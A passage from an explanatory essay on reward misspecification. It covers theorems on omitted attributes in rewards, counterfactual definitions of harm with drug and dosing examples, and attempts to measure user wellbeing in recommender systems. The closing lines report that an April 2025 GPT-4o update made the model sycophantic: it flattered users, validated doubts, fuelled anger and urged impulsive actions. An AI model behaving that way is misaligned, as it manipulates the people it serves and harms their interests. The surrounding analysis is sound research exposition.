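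The bound also doesn't account for how strongly the agent optimises. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to the incomplete contracts economists study, which leave things out sometimes because nobody thought of them and sometimes because no court could observe or verify them. If a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas, law and custom supply the missing terms, but nothing does this for an agent that maximises a reward function.

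*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose reward depends on only J of the L attributes of the world that a person cares about, where J < L. The person's utility U increases with each of the L attributes. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s of the world are possible, and C also increases with every attribute, so the attributes compete for the same resources. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot changes the world gradually until its reward is as high as possible.

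If this process converges, every unrewarded attribute ends at its lowest value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and true utility is their sum. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100, which stands for limited attention and screen space. Wellbeing is very hard to measure, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality. If the feed starts with plenty of diversity and wellbeing, the system might go through these stages:

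| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first because the neglected revenue and engagement were worth improving. It then falls below its starting level while the reward keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their simulation, with a net loss for every pair of rewarded attributes.

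Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed reward that leaves out an attribute eventually pushes utility below whatever level we name. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level fit inside a bounded region. The second is that at least one unrewarded attribute can fall far enough. If the first condition fails, they can construct a reward, and a path that maximises it, along which utility keeps returning to some acceptable level.

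An example with two attributes shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the robot is rewarded for a but not for d, with a + d ≤ 0, and utility is U = −e^(−a) − e^(−d), so each further increase in an attribute adds less utility. At a = d = 0, utility is −2. At a = 5 and d = −5, it is about −148, and it keeps falling as the robot trades away more d for a. If d cannot drop below −1, utility stops falling at about −3.1. If utility is instead a + d, the robot can trade d for a without limit and utility stays the same.

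Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the recommender as meeting the theorem's conditions, but its losses are limited because the constraint squares the attributes. Pushing diversity below 0 would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the system stops there. The spoon example also has a floor, since its true return can't go below 0. Attributes don't always compete, either. Moving the spoon gently may keep more food on it and make the meal more pleasant, in which case rewarding one helps the other. The theorem shows that a missing attribute can be ruinous when attributes share resources and can keep getting worse, so a designer has to check whether a particular system meets both conditions.

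### Including everything is not enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a criticism of this model from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Neth finds the result insightful but objects that it covers only rewards that omit attributes. A reward could include every attribute and still be simpler than what people value.

Cross and colleagues then study rewards that make the agent care about all the right attributes but may trade them off differently from people. Their theorem involves the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If the set of possible attribute values is bounded, some such reward leads to a true utility of η or less exactly when the frontier contains, or comes arbitrarily close to, a state with true utility that low.

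The recommender's frontier includes the point with revenue at 10 and everything else at 0, for a total of 10. If the designer gives revenue a weight of 1 and each of the other three attributes a weight of 0.01, the system ends close to this point, with a true utility of about 10.3. This is worse than the 14.1 from leaving out two attributes. Adding a missing feature can therefore do little good if its weight is far too small.

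Another theorem by Cross and colleagues covers substitutes that differ from true value by more than some tolerance in only a tiny share of states. However small the tolerance and the share, at least one such substitute has its maximum at the state with the lowest true value. They construct it by adding a thin spike to the true value function at that state. They admit that this function is not very natural, and they prove only that such substitutes exist. Estimating how often training produces one would require a probability distribution over the rewards that training yields, which their model doesn't include.

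### Stopping, holding still and switching rewards

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that some changes to the set-up avoid the losses. They further assume that utility is concave, so gains bring diminishing returns, and that the constraint is convex, so mixtures of feasible states are feasible.

One change is to stop the robot from affecting the unrewarded attributes. If the reward equals true utility when these attributes are at their starting values, the two rise and fall together as long as the attributes stay there. But the robot then has to hold constant a set of attributes that the designer could not list, which the authors expect to be hard to do reliably.

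They also let the person intervene at regular intervals, either by switching the robot off or by giving it a new reward. This alone guarantees nothing, because a destructive robot could ruin an unrewarded attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, and the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately. A guarantee becomes possible if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute only to the extent needed to raise its reward. The person should then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity,

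(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

which is the gain in utility per unit of resources. For the recommender this is 1/(2s_i). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and wellbeing, so the designer was right to reward the first two. At the middle stage all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the designer should stop. True utility is then 20, the highest the constraint allows.

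In general, this method guarantees improvement only until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, which may happen before the best state is reached. If the person instead rewards the most and least sensitive attributes at each stage, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged, the process converges to an optimum. Both methods require the robot to move slowly enough for the person to keep up. They also require the person to know every sensitivity, so someone who can't measure wellbeing won't know when the middle stage has arrived.

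In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study rewards that depend only on outcomes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, even though random or simple behaviour is safe. Under these conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives good results. They argue that a reward would need to contain an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences to be safe for an unrestricted agent. They acknowledge that most known cases of agents exploiting their rewards have been harmless.

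### Rewards that grade only observations

Alex Turner makes a more pessimistic argument in a 2019 blog post, *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*. Suppose a reward function gives each camera image the score that a wise and moral person would give it after long thought. That person can't score a black image without knowing what is happening out of the camera's view, and can't tell images of real deaths from faked ones. Turner concludes that for a far-sighted agent with a limited view of the world, there may be no reward function over single observations whose optimal policies do what we want.

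He also points out that a reward can't be judged without its environment. Rewarding blue pixels may lead an agent to look at blue objects, or to show itself a blue screen forever. One commenter describes a robot that should gather blue blocks. Rewarding blue in its camera view might work if the robot can only move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint.

The spoon example from the previous section supports part of this. A reward based on nearness can make refilling the single best choice if the person pushes empty spoons away, but not if they are too weak to do so. So a good reward of this kind exists in some environments but not in others. Turner asserts in the comments, without proof, that any nonzero weighted sum of pixel values would lead an ideal, all-powerful optimiser to disaster. He also accepts that richer observations probably ease the problem, and that it disappears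 in finite, deterministic environments that the agent can observe fully.

Some commenters propose scoring something other than single observations. Turner exempts Christiano and colleagues' method because people judge whole clips. This exemption seems too generous, because the agent still maximises a sum of scores for short stretches of observation. Another commenter suggests scoring the states in the agent's internal model of the world. The designer must then make that model accurate and find the states in it that correspond to, say, diamonds. The commenters disagree about whether a learned concept of a diamond would still pick out diamonds when an agent searches for whatever fits it best.

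Turner no longer endorses the post. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward shapes an agent's habits during training and need not become its goal, so a trained agent may never look for the policy with the highest reward. His argument weakens predictions about what a trained agent will do, but it doesn't supply the information the reward function lacks.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, another blog post, replaces a reward that the agent can't perceive with the expected reward given everything the agent has observed and done so far. This preserves the expected return of every policy, which the average given nearness alone did not do because it mixed slow and fast approaches. A spoon robot that remembers its own speed can assign itself a reward of 0.9 per step after a slow approach and 0.2 after a fast one, which gives the correct totals of 9 and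 3.2. But the robot first needs to know how speed affects spilling, and someone must have checked the spoon to find that out.

The post illustrates the need for such checks with a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see the colours perfectly, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs a ball. In other cases no experiment helps. Suppose one of two buttons does good, each is equally likely to be the one, and nothing the agent can observe depends on which it is. Every policy then has an expected reward of 0.5 per press, while an agent that knew which button does good would get 1. Replacing the reward with its expected value hides this shortfall, because both buttons then give 0.5 and every choice looks optimal. The post therefore studies rewards that some experiment could estimate, even one that takes a lot of effort, such as asking a person.

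## Is harm a property of what happened?

Suppose doctors have two drugs for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Drug A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Drug B cures 80% and kills 20%. A log of who took which drug and who survived would show the same survival rate for both. But nobody who dies after taking drug A would have lived without it, while some of the people drug B kills would have recovered on their own. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use this example to argue that harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, which cannot be determined from outcome statistics alone.

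Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual comparative account, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm. It holds that an action harms someone if, on balance, that person would have been better off had the agent not performed it. Richens and colleagues compare the action with a specific default action, ā, such as giving a placebo or following standard practice.

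### Computing what would have happened

A structural causal model sets each variable by a fixed function of its direct causes and a random noise term. All the chance is in the noise terms, so we can change the action, keep the noise the same and recompute the outcome. In the drug example, the noise consists of three hidden facts about each patient, which the model assumes are independent:

- 50% are robust, and recover without treatment
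- 40% are resistant to drug A, which does nothing for them
- 20% are allergic to drug B, which kills them

An untreated patient survives if robust. A patient on drug A survives if robust or not resistant, so the probability of survival is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A patient on drug B survives if not allergic, and the probability of survival is also 0.8.

If a patient dies after taking drug B, they must have been allergic. Allergy is independent of robustness, so there is a 50% chance that they would have survived untreated. If a patient dies after taking drug A, they must have been resistant and not robust, so they would have died anyway.

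Richens and colleagues define the harm of action a, in context x and with outcome y, as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over y*, the outcomes that the default action could have produced for this person. Y_ā is the outcome they would have had under the default, and U is their utility. Because of the maximum, only cases where they would have been better off count as harm. Benefit, written b, uses the opposite difference. Let U be 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no treatment as the default. A death after drug B then has a harm of 0.5, and a death after drug A has a harm of 0. Since 20% of patients die on either drug, the expected harm is 0.1 for drug B and 0 for drug A.

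### What outcome rates leave open

The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. A trial of drug B can't check this, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. Suppose an unlimited trial shows that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with some drug. If h is the share who would survive untreated but die with the drug, the two rates determine all the other shares:

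| | Dies with the drug | Survives with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survives untreated | h | 0.5 − h |
| Dies untreated | 0.2 − h | 0.3 + h |

No share can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 0.2. If everyone who is allergic to drug B is too frail to survive the disease, the drug harms nobody. If they are all robust, it harms 20% of patients. The trial's outcome rates are the same in both cases, so they do not identify harm, meaning they do not narrow h to a single value.

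This problem is harder to fix than the aliasing in the spoon example, where a sensor for the food would be enough. Here, two populations produce the same outcomes, so even a perfect record of every outcome wouldn't distinguish them.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out an exception. A trial does identify harm if the outcome is certain under at least one of the options. For example, if every untreated patient dies, no drug can harm anyone by this definition.

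A method by Tian and Pearl from 2000 narrows the range by adding data from outside the trial. Suppose only 12% of patients die when they and their doctors decide freely who takes drug B. People who would die with or without the drug die whatever anyone decides, so they make up at most 12% of patients. But 20% die when everyone takes the drug, so at least 8% of patients would die with it but survive without it. The argument requires the patients outside the trial to come from the same population as those in it. It also works only when free choice leads to fewer deaths than both treating everyone and treating nobody, or to more deaths than both.

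### Putting harm into the objective

Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility from an action is its expected benefit minus its expected harm:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

This is 0.3 − 0 for drug A and 0.4 − 0.1 for drug B. An agent that maximises expected utility accepts any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit, so it has no reason to prefer drug A. They therefore propose the harm-penalised utility

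V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y)

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. With λ = 1, drug A scores 0.8 and drug B scores 0.7. An extra unit of harm now has to bring at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit. If drug B is the only drug available and λ is above 3, the agent prefers to withhold it, although survival then falls from 80% to 50%.

Penalising harm is different from penalising risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return minus λ times its variance never makes the clever trade, whatever λ is. It scales the investment up when λ is small and cancels it once λ passes about 0.003. Now suppose the assistant penalises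 harm instead, measured against a default of leaving the investment alone. It multiplies the investment by 20 when λ, now the weight on harm, is below about 11.9, and otherwise makes the clever trade.

Alice's records are enough to compute the harm in this case if her money is too little to move the market, because the market's return then shows what she would have earned by default. Medical records contain nothing that shows what would have happened to a patient by default.

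For agents that act over many steps, Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting λh from the reward at each step. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also defines harm step by step, as the share of people who do worse under the action that is better on average. Comparing the rewards of single steps can miss delayed damage. If a drug injures the patient three steps later, the reward at the time of prescribing may be the same with or without the drug. By the time the injury appears, the comparison starts from a patient who has already taken the drug.

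### Can an ordinary reward do the same job?

A designer could leave out the counterfactuals and subtract extra points for deaths after drug B. This can work perfectly in a fixed environment. Once we fix the causal model, h(a, x, y) is an ordinary function of the context, action and outcome, so a reward with those inputs can include it. The designer needs the causal model only to choose the right penalty, but that penalty may no longer be right if the environment changes.

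Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it is the expected value of some function J(a, x, y). This covers standard rewards and reward models trained on human feedback. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if any of its optimal policies takes such an action. Their main theorem states that for every factual objective, some change in how outcomes arise makes it strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem assumes that:

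- the agent can choose from the default action and at least two others
- for any two of these actions, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other
- no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome

The proof uses two environments with the same outcome rates but different harms. Suppose 50% of people in two new populations survive untreated and 80% survive with either drug. Drug B harms 10% of people in both populations, while drug A harms nobody in one and 20% in the other. For each drug, any function of the drug and the outcome has the same expected value in both populations, so a reward that favours one drug favours it in both and is wrong in one of them. If the reward is indifferent, at least one of its optimal policies is still wrong.

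As worded, the theorem fails for a reward that always favours the default action. Such a reward is never strictly harmful, because the default action causes zero harm and no action can cause less. The proof excludes this case by restricting which actions it compares.

By contrast, maximising the harm-penalised utility with a positive λ is never strictly harmful, because another action with at least as much utility and less harm would score higher. But this assumes that the agent knows the correct causal model of the new environment. Retraining on outcomes wouldn't let the agent work out which of the two populations it was treating. The theorems show that avoiding harm requires extra information, but they don't provide a way to get it.

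### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues tried their method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They used a model from a meta-analysis of randomised trials to predict how much a daily dose reduces symptoms, and measured harm against a dose of zero. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. They justify such a large λ by arguing that medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm. Compared with the 19.3 mg dose, one lower dose halved the expected harm and reduced the drug's effect by only 0.2%, while another cut the harm by 90% and the effect by 2%.

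These percentages make the gain look larger than it is. With the reported parameters, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. Cutting that harm by 90% reduces the average improvement by about 0.2 points, so λ must be over 40 for the trade-off to be worthwhile.

The harm figure also depends on an assumption that trials cannot test. The model gives each patient the same background noise at both doses, so the noise cancels when we compare the doses. If the noise differed between doses, more patients would do worse on the drug than without it, and the expected harm would be higher. The experiment shows how to calculate harm from a causal model, but it does not show that this model is right.

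### Harmful compared with what?

Suppose Bob would be happier if Alice gave him her golf clubs, and she keeps them. She has harmed him if the default action is to give him the clubs, but not if it is to keep them. Most people would say she only failed to benefit him, so Richens and colleagues make keeping the clubs the default. They would make handing them over the default if Alice worked in a golf shop and Bob had already paid.

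Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if its outcome falls below this level and choosing it over some alternative caused that outcome instead of a better one. In their example, a diner who doesn't tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect a tip, but not in much of Europe. The causal structure and the utilities are the same in both places, and only the default differs.

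One objection to measuring harm against a default action is that the default itself can never count as harmful. If a doctor follows clinical guidelines in prescribing a drug and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the doctor has surely harmed the patient, yet following the guidelines is the obvious default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, so to measure the drug's harm we should compare it with no treatment, whatever the guidelines recommend. This answers the objection, but someone must then choose a baseline for each question, using information that is in neither the outcomes nor the causal model.

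The choice can also remove the difference between drugs A and B. Richens and colleagues say that *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a follow-up by Beckers and colleagues, measures harm against the best alternative for each patient. Some people who die on drug A would have survived on drug B, so by this measure drug A causes harm too. If survival is the default utility, the causal model above gives both drugs the same expected harm, 0.16.

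### When something else would have gone wrong

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so a simple comparison of his outcomes with and without Alice's theft implies that she did him no harm. Philosophers call this problem pre-emption.

Beckers and colleagues solve it with a definition of causation that lets us hold some facts fixed while changing others. If we hold fixed that Eve stole nothing, Bob would still have his clubs if Alice hadn't stolen them, so Alice harmed him. Richens and colleagues get the same answer by ignoring the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. They call this path-specific harm, because it counts only some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome.

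The modeller then has to decide which causal routes count towards harm. In one case that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. They use the same causal model for both, but judge intuitively that Alice harmed Bob in the robbery and not in the shooting. They therefore ignore Alice's effect on Eve in the robbery but include her effect on the torturer in the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result.

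Their own definition has trouble with a different case. A soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot the soldier if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the definition implies that the officer harmed him. Richens and colleagues consider this a mistake, because the soldier would have died either way.

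Whether an event counts as harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that swerves into a fence and injures its driver, who would have been hurt worse in the collision this avoided. The manufacturer can argue that the car chose the lesser injury. The driver claims he could have avoided both the fence and the collision if the car had alerted him, an option the manufacturer's model leaves out.

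### Should doctors try to minimise it?

Sarvet and Stensrud contrast counterfactual harm with what they call interventionist harm. A treatment causes interventionist harm if, given what doctors know about the patient, its expected utility is lower than that of no treatment. Drugs A and B both raise survival from 50% to 80%, so neither is harmful by this standard, and an ordinary trial can confirm that.

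Sarvet and Stensrud warn that if policymakers minimise counterfactual harm when the outcome is death, more people will generally die. Withholding drug B when it is the only treatment raises the death rate from 20% to 50%. A defender might reply that a death the doctor causes is worse than one the disease causes. They answer that nobody can normally tell which patients the drug killed and which would have died anyway, so nobody can check by direct observation whether the policy achieved its aim. They say they are not promoting either approach, but they quote Dawid and Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

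The warning applies when an agent gives up survival to reduce harm. Choosing drug A over drug B does not reduce survival, and the remaining difficulty is knowing that drug A is less harmful. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) later argued in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that people who accept counterfactuals and people who reject them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. Withholding drug B cannot be one of these settings, because the two groups would disagree about it.

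Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing treatments in pairs can lead in a circle. They rank six possible outcomes of tuberculosis from 1, death, to 6, a full cure without side effects, and invent three options:

| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
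| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

Between a half and two thirds of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and the same proportion do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches treatments whenever the new one helps at least as many patients as it harms could end up giving weak antibiotics, which harm most patients compared with no treatment.

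Under this definition, harm depends only on whether people are worse off, not by how much. Richens and colleagues' definition includes the size of the loss, and comparing every treatment with one fixed default gives each a single score, so the ranking of treatments can't form a circle. It could if a hospital changed its default each time it adopted a new treatment.

### What a harm feature would have to learn from

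Suppose a designer trains a model to predict harm from human labels, and the labellers see only the treatment and the outcome. The labellers have to guess what would have happened otherwise, so their labels depend on their own causal assumptions. With more labels, the designer can estimate those assumptions more precisely but can't test whether they are correct.

Examining a trained agent's behaviour doesn't avoid the problem either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that an AI's behaviour only puts bounds on how much harm its internal model predicts from a decision.

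When no causal model is available, Richens and colleagues suggest using the largest harm that fits the data. This is cautious, but it gives both drugs a harm of 0.2, so it no longer distinguishes them. An agent with λ above 1.5 would then withhold both, including drug A, which harms nobody.

Measuring the right cause works better. Suppose doctors test everyone in the trial for the allergy to drug B. Allergic patients always die on the drug, so the share of them who survive untreated is the share it would harm. Other patients always survive on it, so it harms none of them. The test identifies the harm because it predicts the outcome of drug B with certainty. It also lets doctors avoid the harm by giving the drug only to patients without the allergy. Few tests are this good, but Sawant and Stensrud note that patient characteristics that predict the outcome can narrow the range, at least when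 the outcome has only two values.

A designer can also use a simulator to test for harm, by replaying a situation with the same random noise and a different action. If a simulated person coughs after a spoonful of food, the designer can rerun the meal without that spoonful and see whether they still cough. The result depends on how accurately the simulator models coughing, and still depends on the default used for comparison. For someone who can't eat unaided, a clumsy meal from a robot may be harmful compared with a meal from a careful human carer, but harmless compared with no meal.

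## Can user wellbeing be computed from what a system records?

Nobody can measure an app's effect on a person by rerunning their evening without it, as a designer can rerun a simulated meal without one of the spoonfuls. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT keep detailed records of what their users do. But these records mostly stop when the user puts the phone down, so they leave out much of what makes a life go well.

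### What the records contain

A recommender system logs engagement, meaning anything a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a workshop with people from seven large platforms. They describe the core of a typical ranking formula as a weighted sum:

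score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(like) + w₃ · P(comment) + …

This is the linear reward w·φ(s) again, with predicted engagements as the state features. Most platforms still rank this way, according to *Bonsai* (2025), although some now add predictions of how users would answer a survey. Chat assistants record the text of each conversation, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how often people come back.

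Wellbeing also depends on how someone sleeps, whether the advice they took worked, and what they later think of the time they spent. Suppose two people each watch 40 minutes of cooking videos after midnight, like three of them and return the next day. One cooks for friends at the weekend, while the other is too tired to do her job. If their logs are identical, no function of the logs can score the two evenings differently. A chat log might do better, because a tired user may mention being tired, but it records only what users choose to type.

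Even events on the platform are hard to trace to their causes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes return visits as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation. A bad day at work is also hard to trace to its causes, and the platform doesn't record it.

### Measuring something nobody can observe

Social scientists often study things they can't observe directly, such as depression, quality of life or socio-economic status. They call these latent constructs and infer them from what they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting number measures the construct it is named after. We can check a bathroom scale against a known weight, but there is no known quantity of wellbeing to check a questionnaire against, so researchers have to combine several kinds of evidence to judge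 its validity.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, apply five kinds from a standard handbook on psychological testing to recommender systems:

- Content: do the observations cover the whole construct? A measure of socio-economic status that includes income but not wealth leaves part of it out.
- Cognitive processes: do people act for the reasons the researchers assume? Twitter users sometimes favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.
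- Internal structure: do the observations relate to each other as theory predicts?
- Relations with other variables: does the measure agree with other measures of the same thing, such as surveys?
- Consequences: what happens when someone uses it to make decisions? If more users complain or leave, the measure may need revising.

A wellbeing score computed only from clicks would fail on content validity alone. Milli, Belli and Hardt conclude that platforms must give users richer ways to provide feedback.

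### Inferring value from "See less often"

They also built a measure and tried it on millions of Twitter users. It estimated something narrower than wellbeing, which was whether a user valued a notification, such as one saying that people they follow had liked a tweet. A hidden variable V is 1 if the user valued the notification and 0 otherwise. They wanted to compute the probability that V is 1 given everything the user did, and to rank notifications by that probability instead of by hand-picked weights.

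Because V never appears in the data, the method needs one behaviour with a known relationship to it, called the anchor. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They also drew a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows showing which variables directly influence which others. The method makes three further assumptions about the anchor:

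- whatever else users did, they press the button at different rates for valued and unvalued notifications
- pressing the button doesn't influence the other recorded behaviours
- once someone presses it, the probability that they valued the notification doesn't depend on whether they clicked or opened it first

Finally, the method requires an estimate of how often people click on notifications they don't value. Milli, Belli and Hardt made this estimate by comparing notifications sent at random with ones an algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones.

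A made-up example with only clicks and favourites shows how the calculation works. Suppose the algorithm sends 100,000 notifications, and we assume users don't value 50,000 of them. Users click on 5% of random notifications, so they should click on 5% of the unvalued ones, or 2,500. If they clicked on 7,000 in total, they valued the other 4,500, so a click implies a 64% chance of value. Suppose they also pressed "See less often" on 50 of the clicked notifications, which is 2% of the 2,500 they clicked on but didn't value. If users clicked on and then favourited 1,000 notifications, and pressed the button on one of these, the same 2% rate means about 50 were unvalued, so favouriting implies a 95% chance of value. This last step assumes that when users click on a notification they don't value, they are equally likely to press the button whether or not they favourited it.

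The answer depends on assumptions that can't be checked from the logs. If users actually valued 20% of the random notifications, the value of a click calculated from the same counts would be 74%. Milli, Belli and Hardt call this part of the method a rough heuristic that needs care.

Their first network treated all behaviours as independent once V is known, and eight of its 13 estimated probabilities were negative. A second network added the obvious prerequisites, such as having to open a tweet before replying to it. It still implied that most behaviours made value less likely than the starting figure of 0.5. They then realised that people often click on a notification to find out what it is before pressing "See less often". Adding arrows from clicking and opening to the button gave much more plausible results:

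| Behaviour | Probability of value without the added arrows | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favouriting | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeting | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The final network also learned that spending a long time in the app is strong evidence of value if a notification brought the user there, but not if they were already in the app when they clicked on the notification.

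These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers corrected the network when its numbers seemed wrong and then judged the new numbers by similar expectations. The network still gave a slightly negative probability for turning notifications off, and the researchers reset it to zero. It also ranked lingering for 20 seconds above favouriting, though people may stare at a post because it upsets them. The study tested only internal structure and did not check whether the scores predicted users' survey answers.

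The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means. Someone watching videos at 2 a.m. may regret it the next day without ever pressing "See less often". A model that uses that button as its anchor can learn which items people dismiss at the time, but the button doesn't record regret that comes later.

### Two preferences in one person

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a platform that sincerely tries to make its users happy can still fail. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, assuming the guest wants more, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. The same assumption might have been right if the bowl had held salad.

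In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a patient self. The patient self gets an average value v̄ from each item while it is still interested, and remains interested after each item with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of what the person would otherwise be doing. The impulsive self moves straight on to the next item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. For someone who visits, the expected session length T and net utility S are

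E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The patient self wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v̄ − W from each. The impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) more items, each of which costs W and brings nothing. The patient self decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if E[S] is negative. With v̄ = 6, W = 1 and q = 0.5, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness p | Average items per session | Net utility |
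|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 12 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

Sessions grow longer while the user gets less out of them, until the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the value of p that maximises engagement always gives the user zero utility.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If we swap the values of p and q, so that p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, the average session is again 11 items, but net utility is 49 instead of 1. Since p and q affect T in the same way, every session length is as likely as before. The platform therefore could not tell the two cases apart from session lengths, however many it collected.

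A small survey could tell the two cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues show that utility eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p. The platform could ask some users after each session how worthwhile it was and compare their answers with session length. It could also ask how long they had meant to stay, and the answer would be two items in one case and ten in the other. The argument is theoretical and depends on the assumption that the patient self's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone who thinks an unplanned evening of silly videos can be good for a person would reject that assumption.

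### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with stated preferences. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

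People rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a typical tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 SD lower. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological timeline. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted, particularly in politics, though it didn't always conflict with it. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study captured each timeline at only one point in time.

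The researchers also reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference. This reduced anger and hostility, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own political side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A stated preference is closer to a considered judgement than a click is, but it may still differ from what is good for the person or for others.

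### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

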